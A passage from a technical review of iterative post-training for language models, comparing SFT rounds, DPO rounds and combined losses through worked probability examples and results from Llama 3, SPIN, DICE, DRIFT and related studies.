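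SPIN needs no scores, because the chosen response always comes from an SFT dataset and the rejected one from the model. Chen and colleagues describe the dataset answers as human, but the dialogues in their experiments came from OpenAI's models.

DICE starts with a model that has already had one DPO round on ordinary preference data. DICE scores each response by how much more likely it is under the latest model than under the previous one. The highest-scoring sample becomes the chosen response in a pair, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. With these scores alone, chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones, so DICE subtracts a penalty proportional to length, set to bring the average length difference close to zero.

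Fixed prompts suit scoring against an answer key, since each problem needs a known answer. New prompts supply fresh problems, but they need a judge that works without a key. Self-Rewarding used a separate, fixed model to write its new prompts.

STaR restarts from the original model in every round to avoid overfitting, so progress passes to the next round only through the answers in the training data. Methods that continue from the previous round's model also keep what that model learned from data no longer in use, including its mistakes. DICE mixes in some of the original preference pairs to reduce forgetting and to avoid relying only on its own imperfect judge.

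### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta alternated SFT and DPO on a large scale to train its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training.

1. Annotators compared two responses to each prompt, written by different models, and rated how strongly they preferred one.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. For each prompt, one of the best recent models wrote 10 to 30 responses, and the reward model picked one.
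4. Meta ran SFT on these picks, along with synthetic data for particular skills and a little human-written data.
5. DPO followed, mainly on the latest comparisons, with beta at 0.1 and an SFT term weighted at 0.2.

The SFT stage started from the pretrained model, so it didn't overwrite the weights from the previous DPO stage. That DPO stage influenced the new model through the responses the DPO-trained model had written. Llama 3's schedule therefore differs from one that alternates the two losses on a single model, where each SFT stage can undo some of the DPO.

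Meta also excluded formatting tokens from the DPO loss because including them could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. The preferred and rejected responses both contain these tokens, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at the same time.

People supplied many of the judgements, so this was only partly self-training. Meta tried training the largest model on its own coding output, but at first this didn't help and sometimes made the model worse. The developers then ran the generated programs through automatic checks and tests, asked the model to fix those that failed, and kept only the ones that passed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

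A stricter filter for other coding data initially lowered benchmark scores, because it mostly removed responses to difficult prompts. Meta solved this by revising some of the hardest examples until they passed. The filter therefore affects which problems, as well as which answers, stay in the training data.

### A 2025 recipe that starts from complaints

Recent research still uses these components, though the data can come from different sources. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses real conversations in which people were unhappy with a chatbot's reply. In its dataset of 88,920 conversations, about 12% showed dissatisfaction and only 5% satisfaction, so examples of bad replies were easier to find than examples of good ones.

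Training begins with DPO on 491 pairs in which a user disliked one reply and liked a revised version. Every later round uses the disliked replies as the rejected responses. Each chosen response is a new sample from the current model, prompted with the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. Each round makes one pass over the pairs. The published algorithm uses a frozen reference model and has no step that updates it.

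No judge checks that the new response is better than the old one. The complaint makes an improvement likely, but a model could misunderstand the complaint. The rejected responses are off-policy because they came from ChatGPT, while the models in training were mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### An idealised calculation

Suppose that training is exact, samples are unlimited and the judge never changes. No real system meets these conditions, but they isolate the effect of repetition. Consider a problem with two correct answers, A and B, which could be different ways of working out the same result, and one wrong answer, C. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

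An SFT round removes the wrong answer, C, and divides the probabilities of A and B by 0.7 so that they sum to 1. For DPO, let correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, with beta at 1. The formula for the best policy then multiplies the probabilities of A and B by $e$ (about 2.72), leaves C unchanged, and rescales all three to sum to 1. The second DPO round uses the first round's result as its reference model.

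| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| One SFT round, or several | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 |
| One DPO round, beta 1 | 0.617 | 0.247 | 0.136 |
| Two DPO rounds, beta 1, reference reset | 0.675 | 0.270 | 0.055 |
| One DPO round, beta 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.270 | 0.055 |

Repeating SFT changes nothing, because after one round there are no wrong answers left to remove. Repeating DPO does help if the reference model is reset. After $T$ such rounds,

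$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is the result of one round with beta divided by $T$. Four rounds at the common setting of 0.1 would therefore allow as much movement from the starting model as one round at 0.025. If the original model remained the reference, a second exact round would give 0.617, 0.247 and 0.136 again.

Both methods multiply the probabilities of A and B by the same number, so A stays 2.5 times as likely as B. The order of the methods doesn't matter. SFT after DPO turns 0.617 and 0.247 into 0.714 and 0.286, and DPO after SFT changes nothing, because no wrong answers remain. An alternating schedule therefore gives the same probabilities as one SFT round. If experiments find that DPO or a mixture works better than SFT, the advantage must come from something this calculation leaves out.

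The calculation also shows a limit of self-training. Removing C raises the probability of a correct answer by a factor of at most 1.43, however many rounds are run, so a correct answer that starts with a probability of one in a million stays extremely rare. Exact training makes the model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but it can't produce a solution the model never writes.

Beta is 1 here to make the changes visible. At 0.1, a single DPO round would reduce C's probability to about 0.00002, almost the same result as SFT. The calculation assumes that the correct answer wins only 73% of comparisons with C, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a reward difference of 1. If an answer key decided the comparisons, the correct answer would always win, and exact DPO would keep pushing C's probability towards zero.

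### Where real training departs from it

With eight samples per problem, B would be missing from 17% of the sample sets. An exact SFT round on one of those sets would reduce B's probability to zero, and later rounds could never bring it back. Real training is less drastic, but a model can lose rarer answers this way. DPO is also limited by its data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that DPO can reach the ideal optimum only with infinitely many preference pairs.

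A model also uses the same parameters for all its answers. In the egg problem from the background section, sample 4 was wrong and sample 7 was correct, but both began with "12 − 5 = 7". If DPO trains on sample 1 as chosen and sample 4 as rejected, it lowers the probability of that opening and makes sample 7 less likely too. The ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers can therefore change even though the judge treats them equally. Shared parameters also make self-training useful beyond the problems in its data, because practice on solved problems can help with unsolved ones.

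Off-policy pairs can change the ratio directly. In SPIN, where the chosen responses come from a dataset, Chen and colleagues show that an exact round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of answers in the dataset and $\lambda$ plays the role of beta. Suppose the dataset contains A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, and $\lambda$ is 2. The first round gives A and B probabilities of 0.44 and 0.56, and the second gives 0.31 and 0.69. The process stops when the model matches the dataset, so the quality of the dataset limits the quality of the model.

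The order of SFT and DPO also matters when SFT uses outside solutions. If 10% of those solutions are wrong, an exact SFT round leaves the model wrong 10% of the time, and a DPO round after it with beta at 1 lowers the error rate to about 4%.

When the judge gives graded scores, repeated DPO rounds can turn small score differences into large differences in likelihood. Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.8, and the model starts out 2.5 times as likely to produce A as B. With beta at 0.1, each exact DPO round multiplies that ratio by about 7.4. If the reference is reset to the latest model before each round, A would be about 1,000 times as likely as B after three rounds. An SFT round that accepted both answers would leave the ratio unchanged.

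### When the judge changes with the model

DICE's judge depends on the model, but in the ideal case it adds no new information. After an exact first round, the implicit reward ranks answers as the original reward did. The second round then repeats the first and gives the same 0.675, 0.270 and 0.055. DICE in effect continues in the direction of its first round of preference training. In practice, it can still benefit from applying its judge to new responses.

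*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a judge that changes from round to round. A response's reward is its log-probability under the current model, which is also the reference for the round. If the KL penalty has a weight of 1, an exact round squares every response's probability and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
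|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| After one round | 0.658 | 0.105 | 0.237 |
| After two rounds | 0.866 | 0.022 | 0.112 |

A gains probability because it was already the most likely answer. B is also correct, but it loses probability faster than C, which is wrong. If A and C had swapped starting probabilities, the model would have ended up assigning 87% probability to the wrong answer.

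Fu and colleagues measure how hesitant a model is with a number $\kappa$, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of its most likely response. In the example, $\kappa$ falls from 2 to 1.15 in two rounds. They count a round as a failure on a prompt if the new model gives its favourite response a probability of at most one half. For a single round, they prove that there are hard cases in which the failure rate is at least of the order of

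$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_0$ is the starting value, $n$ the number of samples and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate models. A hesitant model may therefore need a very large number of samples. Over several rounds the effect of $\kappa_0$ fades exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

This helps explain how such a loop can settle down from a poor start. It doesn't explain why the answers should get better, because the proof is about the model's confidence in its favourite response, not whether that response is correct. The proof also assumes that the favourite always keeps some minimum probability. This is hard to satisfy for long responses, since a response of 100 tokens with probabilities of 0.9 each has a $\kappa$ of about 38,000. The judge in Yuan and colleagues' experiments also differed, scoring responses against written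 criteria.

### Resetting the reference model

SPIN, DICE and Pang and colleagues' method all use the previous round's model as the new reference. This resets every pair's DPO weight to 0.5 at the start of a round, so the model can keep learning even if it has moved far from the original. But beta then limits how far the model moves within each round, not in total. Any mistake the previous model learned also becomes part of the new reference.

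In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) studied this risk by adding errors to the preference labels. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of the SFT model. With the original labels, the win rate rose from 58.2% after the first round to 63.9% after the third. When they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10% of the pairs, the win rate peaked at 61.5% in the second round and fell to 59.7% in the third.

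The remedy is to use a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far as the reference, with the averaging weights trained on preference data. With 10% of the labels swapped, this gave a win rate of 68.4% after three rounds, compared with 63.7% for a plain average. The method also raised the final win rate to 70.8% when no labels were swapped, so it does more than protect against wrong labels. No run kept the original reference throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from resetting it.

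Some methods update the reference on a different schedule. TR-DPO, for example, updates it during training, either by moving it gradually towards the current model or by replacing it at intervals.

### Why the DPO signal weakens

In the idealised calculation, C's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.136 and then to 0.055. With eight samples, the chance that none is wrong, which leaves no pair to train on, rises from 6% to 31% and then to 64%.

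Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 in the first two rounds to 1.3 in the last two so that the model would keep producing wrong answers. The gains still shrank, which they linked partly to reusing the same problems. A higher temperature also produces mistakes that the model would rarely make at normal settings, and training it to make these responses even less likely could increase the squeezing effect. Llama 3's developers instead made the prompts harder as the model improved.

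A judge that gives scores nearly always provides a best and a worst response to pair, but the two can become too similar. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Llama-3.1-8B during Self-Rewarding training. Over four rounds, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more alike.

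They argue that this makes the DPO gradient vanish. Resetting the reference doesn't prevent it, because the weight on the pair is not what shrinks. What gets smaller is the difference between the pushes on the two responses. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the two responses, their bound is

$$\big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big\rVert \le C\, \lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

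The constant $C$ can differ from pair to pair, so the bound forces the gradient towards zero only if $C$ doesn't grow as the representations converge. The smaller difference in scores is a problem even without the theorem, because a judge is more likely to misrank two nearly equal responses. Training on very similar responses can also cause likelihood displacement.

The simplest remedy is to discard weak pairs. Yuan and colleagues dropped pairs with equal scores, and Llama 3's developers kept only pairs in which annotators rated one response "better" or "significantly better" than the other. This improves the average pair but leaves fewer pairs to train on as the responses become more alike.

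The temporal method uses responses from older and newer models to keep the chosen and rejected responses different. In each round, the current model and the initial model both write seven responses to a prompt. The best response from the current model is the chosen one, and the worst from either model is the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses. The best of these replaces the chosen response if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the resulting pairs.

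Each round of the temporal method requires two training runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four of Self-Rewarding. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4% with the temporal method and 19.7% with Self-Rewarding. One possible drawback is that the initial model's worst responses become less and less likely under the current model, which, on the squeezing account, would make it riskier to lower their probability further.

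DRIFT also keeps its rejected responses fixed while the chosen ones improve. In a five-round test on Qwen2.5-7B, its score on a benchmark of real user requests rose until the fourth round, whereas SPIN and iterative DPO peaked after the first. However, the iterative DPO baseline in the tests on real conversations had no judge and treated a response written with the user's complaint in view as better than one written without it. The comparison may therefore understate what iterative DPO can do.

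The DRIFT paper also proves that the method's average gradient stays above a minimum size, assuming that a fixed share of pairs keep a substantial DPO weight and that the gradients for their two responses remain different. These assumptions already include most of the conclusion, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

### When on-policy pairs are the better choice

A model's own samples are not always the best data for DPO. Sun and colleagues ran two rounds of DPO on three models, using on-policy or off-policy pairs in each round. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, which contains answers from various other models. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

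| Pairs used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

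Llama-3 did better with on-policy pairs in both rounds. Phi-2 did better with off-policy pairs, though its scores hardly changed. Zephyr did best with off-policy pairs first and on-policy pairs second. Reversing that order lowered its final score by 11 points, although order makes no difference in the idealised calculation.

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A model that rarely writes good responses needs varied examples to learn what the judge prefers. Once it can write good responses, it benefits more from high-quality pairs close to its own output. This fits the limit in the idealised calculation, where reweighting a model's own answers can't supply good ones it never writes.

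One experiment separated quality from variety by training Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, and they were better but less varied than the UltraFeedback responses. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data. On-policy pairs added 12.5 points at that stage, so being close to the model's own output may have helped, in addition to quality.

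Developers can estimate before training whether on-policy or off-policy data will work better. In Sun and colleagues' test, the preference model that will label the pairs compares responses from the model being trained with off-policy responses to the same prompts. If the model's own responses win more than half the comparisons, the test predicts that on-policy data will work better. They won 62% for the starting version of Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and the test correctly predicted the better choice for the first round in each case.

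The test was wrong for Zephyr after an on-policy round. The model's responses won 58% of the comparisons, but off-policy pairs then improved the model by 8.5 points and on-policy pairs by 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the on-policy responses, which won only 46% of comparisons on a measure that adjusts for length.

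## SFT rounds, DPO rounds and mixtures compared

SFT rounds, DPO rounds and any mixture of them reach nearly the same result in the idealised calculation. In real training their results differ, and experiments have found different schedules to be best. Wu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, giving every schedule the same models, problems and number of samples. Most other studies compare the two methods over a single round, or run several rounds of only one.

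### Three schedules on the same models and problems

Wu and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which date from 2023 and 2024, on four datasets: CommonsenseQA (CSQA), with five-option multiple-choice questions; GSM8K, with grade-school maths problems; MATH, with harder problems from school competitions; and MBPP, with tasks that require short Python programs. Each model began with one stage of SFT on the dataset's own solutions, then went through SFT rounds, DPO rounds or rounds that alternated between the two. In every round, the latest model wrote 50 answers to each problem and was trained further on those answers after they were marked.

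The table gives the accuracy of the best round under each schedule, with the highest figure in each row in bold.

| Model | Task | After first SFT stage | SFT rounds | DPO rounds | Alternating rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | CSQA | 65.4% | 72.2% | 73.4% | **74.1%** |
| | GSM8K | 41.6% | **53.9%** | 48.5% | 52.9% |
| | MATH | 5.9% | **8.1%** | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| | MBPP | 19.0% | 21.4% | **23.6%** | 22.0% |
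| Mistral-7B | CSQA | 73.4% | 77.8% | **79.9%** | 79.6% |
| | GSM8K | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | **72.8%** |
| | MATH | 11.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% | **17.6%** |
| | MBPP | 35.2% | 35.8% | **37.0%** | 36.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | CSQA | 75.4% | 78.1% | 79.0% | **80.5%** |
| | GSM8K | 66.4% | 69.1% | 71.0% | **73.3%** |
| | MATH | 15.3% | **18.7%** | 15.7% | 17.7% |
| | MBPP | 44.2% | 44.8% | **46.4%** | 45.6% |

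Alternating rounds were best in five of the twelve cases, DPO rounds in four and SFT rounds in three. Average accuracy across the twelve rose from 42.9% to 47.0% with SFT rounds, 47.3% with DPO rounds and 48.3% with alternating rounds, so using any of the three schedules affected average accuracy more than the choice between them.

Alternating never came last, which is the better argument for it. It was at most 1.6 points behind the best schedule, while SFT rounds alone were more than 4 points behind in one case and DPO rounds alone were more than 5 points behind in another. A developer who didn't know which method suited a task would have risked the least by alternating.

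Some of the differences are too small to mean much. On MBPP, which has 500 test problems, DPO rounds beat alternating rounds by eight, three and four problems for the three models. Wu and colleagues also picked the best round by its accuracy on the test set. The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, so the table overstates the accuracy a developer would get by choosing the round on separate data.

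The training settings also differed. Each SFT round made three passes over its data, while each DPO round made one, with a learning rate five to ten times lower. Beta was 0.3, three times the common setting, so the DPO rounds kept the model fairly close to the reference model. A different beta or learning rate might have changed the ranking.

Under all three schedules, the gains levelled off after four or five rounds, and accuracy sometimes fell slightly after that. *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for SFT rounds on shopping assistants. The first round brought the largest gain, and training stopped after five because the sixth made the model worse.

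### A rule for choosing between them

Wu and colleagues proposed predicting the best schedule from what they call correct answer coverage, the share of the first model's samples that are correct. DPO rounds or alternating rounds performed best when more than half the samples were correct, and SFT rounds usually did when fewer were. The rule fits eleven of the twelve cases. The exception is Mistral-7B on MATH, where 14% of the samples were correct but alternating rounds beat SFT rounds by 2.2 points.

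The fit is limited evidence for the rule. Above one half, the rule accepts two of the three schedules, so a random guess would be right two times in three. Wu and colleagues also derived the rule from the same twelve results that support it, and they call it preliminary.

The coverage figures for MBPP are puzzling too. They range from 54% to 63%, but the same models solved only 19% to 44% of the test problems with their single most likely answer. Random samples are rarely so much better than the most likely answer. This gap may arise because some of the figures come from training problems, since the paper defines coverage on the test set in one place and on the training set in another.

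If we use the first model's test accuracy instead, all three MBPP cases fall below one half. DPO rounds were best in all three, so the rule would then fit only eight of the twelve cases. Results on other models give some support to the underlying idea that a weak model gains more from SFT, but they don't support a threshold of exactly one half.

### Most newly solved problems were already within reach

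A rise in accuracy could mean that the model has learned to solve new kinds of problem, or that it more often gives answers it could already produce. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues took the test problems that Mistral-7B failed after the first SFT stage but solved in a later round. They gave the model from the first SFT stage up to 64 attempts at each problem, and it solved nearly all of them.

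This fits the idealised calculation, in which training multiplies the probabilities of answers the model already writes. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail on its first, but has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. The test means little for CSQA, because 64 random guesses among five options would almost always include the right one. It is more informative for maths, although faulty working can still lead to a right final answer.

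Two later studies agree. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran one round of DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, using an answer key. On 500 problems from MATH, the share solved with one attempt rose from 64.2% to 74.2%, while the share solved at least once in eight attempts went from 87.8% to 87.6%. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares DPO with SFT on formal reasoning problems whose solutions a program can check. With a 4-billion-parameter model, both methods solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. DPO alone solved another 25, and SFT alone solved another 8. DPO's main advantage was solving the same problems more consistently.

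### Diversity and transfer

Wu and colleagues also measured how varied Mistral-7B's 50 samples per problem were. They counted distinct word sequences, compared the meanings of the responses using a separate language model, and, for maths, counted distinct equations. Diversity fell on all these measures under all three schedules, among both right and wrong answers. Responses varied slightly more in meaning after DPO rounds than after SFT rounds.

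Training on a model's own correct answers doesn't always reduce diversity. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, this kind of training increased diversity, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it. Both changes were in the same direction across three random seeds.

The schedules differed more in how well their gains carried over to other problems. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH, which are harder. DPO rounds raised accuracy on the MATH problems. SFT rounds lowered it, as did alternating rounds, the schedule that did best on GSM8K.

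They argue that even the improvement from DPO rounds came at the expense of hard problems. Their evidence is a measure of the gap between the easiest level and the hardest:

$$\text{disparity} = \frac{\text{accuracy on level 1} - \text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}$$

This gap widened under all three schedules, which means accuracy rose proportionally more on easy problems than on hard ones. The model may still have improved on hard problems. For example, if accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on level 1 and from 5% to 6% on level 5, the disparity would go from 0.875 to 0.88.

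The loss of transfer may also depend on model size. When Wu and colleagues ran five alternating rounds on Llama-2-70B, accuracy on GSM8K again peaked and then declined, and diversity again fell, but this time accuracy on MATH improved. They suggest that larger models generalise better from this training. However, they also trained the larger model with a different method, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, so size was not the only difference.

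### Adding the joint loss to the comparison

None of these schedules used the joint loss, which adds an SFT term to DPO. Pang and colleagues compared this loss with SFT and with DPO on Llama-2-70B-Chat. For GSM8K, the model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, from which they made at most ten preference pairs per problem. They used 1,000 problems held out from the training set to decide when to stop training. They repeated the experiment on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

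| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| Joint loss, round 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| Joint loss, round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Joint loss, round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
| Joint loss, round 4 | 81.6% | – | – |

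SFT on the chosen responses is the same as one round of STaR. It beat DPO on both sets of maths problems, but DPO did better on the science questions. The joint loss beat both methods on all three tasks, although on MATH its first round was only 0.9 points ahead of SFT.

Running SFT and then DPO did worse than combining them in one loss. On both maths sets, the sequence did worse than either method alone, and on MATH it left the model worse than before training. Starting the joint loss from the SFT model made no difference on GSM8K, where the model again reached 73.1%. The benefit therefore came from including the SFT term during DPO.

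The table doesn't compare the methods over several rounds, because Pang and colleagues ran multiple rounds only with the joint loss. Further SFT rounds might have closed part of the 16-point gap between one SFT round and four joint-loss rounds. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, SFT rounds raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 12 points.

The rounds corrected many of the original model's most common answers, rather than only making the model give them more often. When Pang and colleagues took the most common answer among 32 samples, the original model got 70.7% of the GSM8K test problems right. After four rounds, the trained model got 81.6% right with a single answer and 88.7% with the most common of 32. This is possible because training uses an answer key, so correct answers are preferred even when they start out less common than a particular mistake.

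### Why SFT on right answers also favours wrong ones

Pang and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses during training. SFT on the chosen responses raised both, and they stayed close together. Training with the joint loss raised the log-probabilities of the chosen responses and lowered those of the rejected ones.

SFT has this effect because right and wrong solutions from the same model share a format, a style and often their first steps. Suppose a right and a wrong solution differ only at the end. If SFT on the right one raises the log-probability of the shared text by 6, raises that of the correct ending by 1 and lowers that of the wrong ending by 1, the right solution gains 7 and the wrong one still gains 5. The extra probability comes from responses written in other ways. The ratio of the right solution's probability to the wrong one's is now 7.4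 times what it was, so the model has learned something about which ending is correct, but most of the training's effect was on the text that both solutions share.

DPO avoids this because the terms for any beginning shared by the chosen and rejected responses cancel. In these experiments, plain DPO had the opposite problem of making the chosen responses less likely, especially after SFT on those same responses. By Rafailov and colleagues' argument, a fall is expected in this case because the reference model closely matches the chosen responses. The fall may therefore be partly normal, but here accuracy fell too.

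Pang and colleagues suggest that the rise in the probability of rejected responses could explain why SFT lagged behind the joint loss. The timing fits this explanation, but they didn't test it separately. The rise isn't harmful in itself, because accuracy depends on how probable right answers are compared with wrong ones.

*APT*, by Rao, Lin and colleagues (2025), also compares the three losses on identical data. They started from a version of Llama-2-7B already trained on maths, code and general instructions. The rejected responses were the model's own poor answers, and the chosen ones were the reference answers from the datasets.

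| Task | Before | SFT | DPO | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 34.1 | 32.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| Code | 25.0 | 28.1 | 27.4 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 19.1 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 23.7 |

The joint loss was again best on every task, though by only 0.1 on code. SFT was worse than no further training on two of the three tasks. The model had already trained on many of these reference answers, so it had little to learn from more SFT on them, while its own mistakes gave it new training data for DPO. These figures are for one round. When Rao and colleagues ran several rounds of the joint loss, most of the improvement came from the first.

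### More data or another round

A second round gives a model more training data as well as newer samples. To separate the two effects, Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in the first round. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73.1% to 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after a second round, so most of the second round's gain came from updating the model and sampling again. Doubling the data for the STaR round raised its accuracy from 65.2% to 66.9%.

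*IRIS* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a different test. In the SPIN setup, where the model's own responses are the rejected ones, training for five epochs on the first set of model responses worked less well than moving on to a second round with new ones. *IRIS* suggests that the old responses become less informative because the model improves and no longer makes the mistakes they contain.

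As a model improves, a fixed set of prompts can yield fewer wrong answers to pair, even with new samples. In Pang and colleagues' experiment on science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. On GSM8K, where pairs remained plentiful, the gain still shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth.

### DPO rounds on Qwen2.5

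DPO without an SFT term can work well over many rounds when the starting model is strong. Tu and colleagues ran six rounds of DPO, with no SFT stage, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 2024 model already trained heavily on maths. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones on 8,000 problems from MATH. The average score over five maths benchmarks rose from 32.0% to 48.2%.

Two reinforcement learning methods, applied to the same model and a similar number of problems, averaged 48.8% and 47.7% across the five benchmarks. One of them used 32 H100 GPUs for a day and a half, while the DPO rounds took about a day on four less powerful GPUs. The averages are too close to rank the methods, because two of the benchmarks are competitions with only a few dozen problems.

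Accuracy had nearly stopped improving after three rounds. Tu and colleagues then raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 for two rounds and to 1.2 for the last round, and saw further gains. They attribute the gains to more varied samples, but they report no run with a constant temperature, so the extra rounds may have helped even without the higher temperatures.

In a separate experiment on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, they used a reward model that scores each step of a solution. They retrained it every round on new samples labelled by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. Averaged over four maths benchmarks, the accuracy of the model's single answer rose from 56.7% to 62.7% in the first round, then to 64.0% and 65.8%. But on three of the four benchmarks, the most common answer among 64 samples was most accurate after the first round. On MATH, for example, it was right 78.4% of the time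 before training, and 81.4%, 80.6% and 81.0% after the three rounds. On these three benchmarks, the later rounds seem mainly to have brought the model's single answer closer to its most common one. On the fourth, Minerva-Math, the most common answer improved in every round, from 27.2% before training to 37.5% after the third.

The same study ran SFT only on training solutions that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten step by step. Qwen2.5 did worse after this SFT than when it was just instructed to reason step by step, which Tu and colleagues blame on the quality of the training data. Since they ran no SFT rounds on the model's own answers, their results don't show that DPO rounds would beat SFT rounds on Qwen2.5.

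DPO barely improved Llama-3.1-8B. One round with the answer key raised its average from 25.4% to 25.7%, and the best of four ways of choosing pairs reached 26.5%. Tu and colleagues think Qwen2.5 benefits because it already tends to check and reconsider its work, a tendency that DPO can strengthen and that Llama lacks. In the Qwen2.5 runs, phrases such as "Let's re-evaluate" appeared from the start and became more common.

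Wu and colleagues' results on a closely related model suggest a simpler explanation, that the difficulty of the problems relative to the model's ability may matter more than its habits of reasoning. Their DPO rounds raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B on MATH only from 15.3% to 15.7%, but SFT rounds raised it to 18.7%. The model could therefore learn from its own answers to these problems, but it learned little through DPO with those settings. On the easier GSM8K, DPO rounds improved the same model by 4.6 points.

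### When the judge is unreliable

An answer key is seldom wrong about the final answer. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied what happens when the people who write the solutions and judge the answers are often wrong. Most of their experiments used small language models in place of these people. In one, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote the SFT solutions for a 7-billion-parameter model and then judged its answers.

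SFT still worked reasonably well, and the larger model became more accurate than the smaller one that taught it. DPO rounds after SFT added little or nothing, so Ye and colleagues proposed using the judge's comparisons to improve the SFT data instead. Each round of iterative label refinement goes as follows:

1. Split the SFT dataset into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it wasn't trained on. This stops it from simply repeating the mistakes it has memorised.
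3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Where the judge prefers the new answer, put it in the dataset, replacing at most 15% of the answers per round.
5. Train the original base model on the revised dataset by SFT.

On GSM8K, accuracy over four rounds was:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO rounds | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
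| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Refinement also did better than DPO on database queries, on following instructions safely and on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. In a smaller study, people wrote 1,000 answers in one to two minutes each and compared answers in under a minute. Over two rounds, refinement improved the model more than DPO did.

Refinement can work even with a poor judge, as long as good replacements outnumber bad ones. Suppose that in 100 cases the existing answer is wrong and the new one is right, and in another 100 the reverse is true. A judge that is right 60% of the time will fix 60 answers and spoil 40, so the dataset gains 20 correct answers. The judge is still necessary, because performance fell on every task when Ye and colleagues replaced answers without using it.

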